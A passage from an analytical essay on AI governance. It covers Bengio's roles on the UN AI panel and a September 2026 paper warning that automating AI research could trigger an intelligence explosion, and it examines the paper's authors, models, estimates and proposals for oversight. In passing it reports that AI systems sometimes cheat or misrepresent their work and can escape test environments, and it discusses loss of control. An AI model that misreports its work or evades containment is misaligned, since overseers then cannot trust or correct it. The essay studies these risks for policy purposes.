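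The panel's report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but contains no declarations of the members' interests. The *Science* paper does include such declarations for its authors. The IPCC's assembly of member governments sets a policy on conflicts of interest, but the UN resolution made no similar arrangement for the panel.

Bengio's position is defensible. Few scientists have both his technical knowledge and the trust of so many governments, and a rule against public advocacy would either silence people who see a danger or keep them off the panels. He also has less power over the UN panel than over the safety report, because he shares the chair and the panel's 40 members control the text.

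The overlap between the two assessments worries me more than the speeches do. The UN panel cites the safety report as its source for the evidence dilemma, for the claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and for its view that existing governance is insufficient. It lists the report twice in its references, under two numbers. Mila, the institute Bengio founded, helps run the safety report's secretariat and says that several of its people contributed to the UN report. A minister who finds the same warning in both documents might reasonably think a second group of scientists had confirmed it, but in places the UN panel is citing the safety report.

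On 13 October Bengio, the panel's co-chair, signed the letter from about 400 scientists on containing AI with advanced hacking abilities. The signatories came from 34 countries, according to Report. They want developers to keep new frontier models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and they want a registry of serious incidents that would eventually become public. They also want governments to require incident reporting, which the panel's brief had reviewed as a useful practice three weeks earlier.

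Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency for frontier AI, according to IPS Journal. The panel will present its next annual report at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. By then, it should have had a chance to consult scientists outside its membership.

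## The September 2026 paper by academics and company scientists on AI that builds AI

On 28 September 2026, a week after the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack, Bengio, Hinton and 20 others, including senior scientists from the companies that build frontier AI, published another warning. They think that if AI took over the work of developing AI, it could cause an "intelligence explosion" that would compress years of AI progress into months or less. The *Science* paper of 2024 had allowed a decade or two for AI to outperform people in many critical domains, but an intelligence explosion could leave governments far less time.

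### Authors, publisher and review

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give their employers as follows:

| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| AI company | Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) |
| University and AI company | Anton Korinek (Virginia, Anthropic) |
| University | Andrew Barto (Massachusetts Amherst); Geoffrey Hinton and Sheila McIlraith (Toronto, Vector Institute); Jeff Clune (British Columbia, Vector Institute); Yoshua Bengio (Montréal, Mila, LawZero); Dawn Song (Berkeley); Hilary Greaves, Ben Bariach and Philip Torr (Oxford); Thore Graepel (University College London); Christoph Winter (Cambridge, Institute for Law & AI); Sören Mindermann (Cambridge) |
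| Think tank or research group | Alan Chan (GovAI), Sam Manning (GovAI, Foundation for American Innovation), Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation), Girish Sastry (Guidelight), Tom Davidson (Forethought), Daniel Eth (AI Policy Institute) |

Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Song is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), but the paper itself lists only her post at Berkeley. Counting Song, five of the 22 authors work for AI companies, though all wrote in a personal capacity.

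The paper belongs to a working paper series from GovAI and Cambridge's Programme on AI Science & Policy, according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Four of its authors work at GovAI or the programme. The authors thank colleagues for feedback but mention no journal or outside review, so the paper has about the same standing as the *Science* paper had when it was a preprint.

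Seven of the 22 also signed the *Science* paper: Bengio, Hinton, Song, Clune, McIlraith, Torr and Mindermann. Four of that paper's authors worked in China, but none of the 22 lists a Chinese employer. This is a weakness in a paper that recommends international agreements on the pace of AI development.

### The feedback loop and the evidence that it has begun

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, meaning the algorithms, code, data and research methods behind AI. Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately. The model then does more of the research, and faster, which has much the same effect as hiring more researchers. The extra research produces a still better model, and the cycle repeats.

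The paper estimates how large an automated research workforce could become. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would leave no computing power for its customers. But even 1% of the lowest figure would be 20,000 researchers, so the argument could hold even if the estimate is much too high.

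Most of the evidence that the loop has begun comes from the companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The second figure is more relevant, because a company can produce a lot of code without making much progress.

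Some evidence also comes from outside the frontier companies. Clune and others built an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have laxer standards than main conferences. They also acknowledge that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

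### What could stop an explosion

The obstacle that the authors analyse in most detail is diminishing returns. As researchers use up the easy ideas in a field, it takes more and more of them to keep up the same pace. The authors use an equation that economists apply to innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and fades if it is less than 1.

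Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Their estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress will be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

These figures are very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval includes values of r below 1, which would rule out an explosion. Computing power also grew rapidly in the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, so they may have credited researchers with progress that came from more computing power. That would make their estimate of r too high, though leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training would make it too low. The equation also can't hold for long. If the doublings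 continue to shorten at the same rate, progress becomes infinite after about 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models fail in the limit.

Computing power could also be a bottleneck, because researchers need it for experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. According to the paper, settling this will require more data.

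Training data could also run short, since the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and quickly check whether they worked, but progress in biology might still depend on slow and expensive experiments.

Chan and colleagues have less evidence on the remaining obstacles. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation could overcome this, but Davidson and Korinek helped to produce that result, and it assumes that hardware research is automated too. Large training runs can take three months or more, and the authors have no direct evidence of how much this would slow the loop. They therefore show that an explosion is compatible with current evidence, but not that one is likely.

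### An estimate of how strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough for AI to keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human staff or computing power. In their basic model, this happens if a 1% rise in the efficiency of algorithms increases the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. When AI does all the research, this condition is essentially the same as r > 1.

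But people still do much of the research, so the economists also made a rough calculation for the present. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They concluded that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but has been getting stronger and could soon sustain itself.

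Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, so the gap between 9% and 15% is less informative than it looks. In a note for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

This estimate is consistent with the paper by Chan and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of it and accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold. Their figure of 17 months describes what could happen after full automation, while the 9% describes partial automation today. The two groups are not fully independent, because each thanks members of the other for comments.

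### How near the authors think it is

Press accounts gave different impressions of how close an intelligence explosion is. 정 (2026), in the Korean news article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, reported that the researchers expected AI to automate most months-long research projects within two years. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, stressed that an explosion was "far from certain", but also wrote that self-improving models "will create" one.

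Chan and colleagues write that AI is "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years". They are much less confident that this will lead to an explosion, saying only that it "could".

Even the forecast about months-long projects is more tentative than the Korean article suggests. The authors base the mid-2028 date on "some tentative extrapolations", explained in an endnote. By METR's measure, the length of the tasks AI can complete used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months.

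The paper was published 21 months before mid-2028. If AI could do a one-day task in September 2026, and the length of task it could do doubled every three months, it would reach 128 working days, or about six months, by mid-2028. If the length doubled every seven months, it would reach only eight days. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the recent trend continuing. METR's usual measure also requires AI to succeed only half the time.

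### What the authors recommend

The authors want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research. Governments could require companies to report how much of the work AI does, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They could also place independent auditors inside the companies, much as the American nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors. Current reporting laws, including California's SB 53, either don't adequately cover internal use of AI in research or don't specify what companies should measure.

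They also want governments to develop ways to slow an explosion. These include safety conditions for continued development, limits on how fast AI's capabilities may increase, and the option to pause particular research jobs in data centres. Countries would need tools to verify that others were keeping to any agreement. The remaining proposals would prepare society for the effects, for instance through emergency plans and safeguards against using AI to seize power.

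Most of these are measures that policymakers "should consider". The authors warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. GovAI's summary page for *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is blunter, and lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among policymakers' urgent priorities.

The *Science* paper had called for more from companies, including safety cases, licences for the most dangerous systems and a third of research budgets for safety. Conditions on continued development could work much like a licence, but the new paper leaves open whether governments should impose them. Asking less of companies may have made it easier for their scientists to sign, or the signatories may think governments need better information first.

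The new paper has much better evidence than the *Science* paper that AI can do research and escape a test environment. It adds little on how a loss of control would lead to extinction, and cites the *Science* paper and the second International AI Safety Report, neither of which explains this in much detail.

The 22 authors, who come from companies, universities and think tanks, report no disagreements among themselves. They probably disagree on how likely an explosion is, but the paper gives no probabilities. It has more authors who work at AI companies than the *Science* manuscript does, but unlike the manuscript, it has no declaration of interests.

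### What the company scientists add

Pachocki and Clark can see how much research AI does at their companies long before outsiders can. They would be well placed to know if the published figures were badly misleading, so their signatures are some evidence that the figures are roughly right.

The paper's company data had already appeared elsewhere, so having company scientists sign it added less information than one might expect. Clark can't independently confirm the 80% figure, because he also co-wrote its source, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The paper calls on governments to collect figures that OpenAI and Anthropic could publish themselves, such as the division of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues have listed data that they think companies could feasibly share. The company scientists wrote in a personal capacity, but that probably didn't free them to disclose such data.

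Their jobs also give them conflicting interests. Talk of self-improving AI can attract investors. *AI面临失控？*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, notes that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million. It also contrasts Pachocki's call that month for laboratories to slow down voluntarily with OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher in under two years. But embedded auditors and limits on research would burden the authors' employers, which makes a scientist's call for them more believable than a call for subsidies would be.

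In interviews with 25 people about automating AI research, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers may know something the academics don't, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join those companies. The company scientists' signatures on the September paper are ambiguous for the same reason. They make the warning harder to dismiss as outsiders' speculation, but they can't replace data that outsiders can check.

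### Responses up to December 2026

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). No government seems to have responded to it directly. InfoCom contrasted the paper's call for international agreements with Donald Trump's statement at the United Nations that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. RMF24's *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają* reported that Trump considered existing rules sufficient. Shortly before the paper appeared, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for responding to AI incidents, which resembles one of the paper's proposals.

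LeCun took no part in the paper, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* noted. Sceptics had already made several of the main counterarguments. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI will become central to AI development, but predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring more waste and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

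The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Chan and colleagues cite, argued in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He stresses how long each cycle of AI building AI takes. If every new generation takes at least a month to build, for example, there can be no more than 12 generations in a year, however capable each one is.

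*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a problem for the paper's emphasis on collecting data. Experts disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate or level off, partly because they make different assumptions about how AI research works. New data may therefore not settle the question, and governments may be unable to detect or rule out an explosion in AI progress in advance. Reporting rules would still help governments notice incidents and weak oversight, but may not provide the clear warning the authors hope for.

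In November, Smith (2026) wrote in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that he increasingly doubted whether an explosion would happen was the right debate to have about AI safety. In September his blog had published a guest post by Ramez Naam, who argued that an explosion was not imminent. The AI Futures Project disagreed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* lists the project's November forecast in its references, with a title to the effect that an explosion in 2027 looked likely "after all".

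Others wanted much stronger action than the paper recommends. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) criticised Anthropic, which Clark co-founded. That autumn Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.
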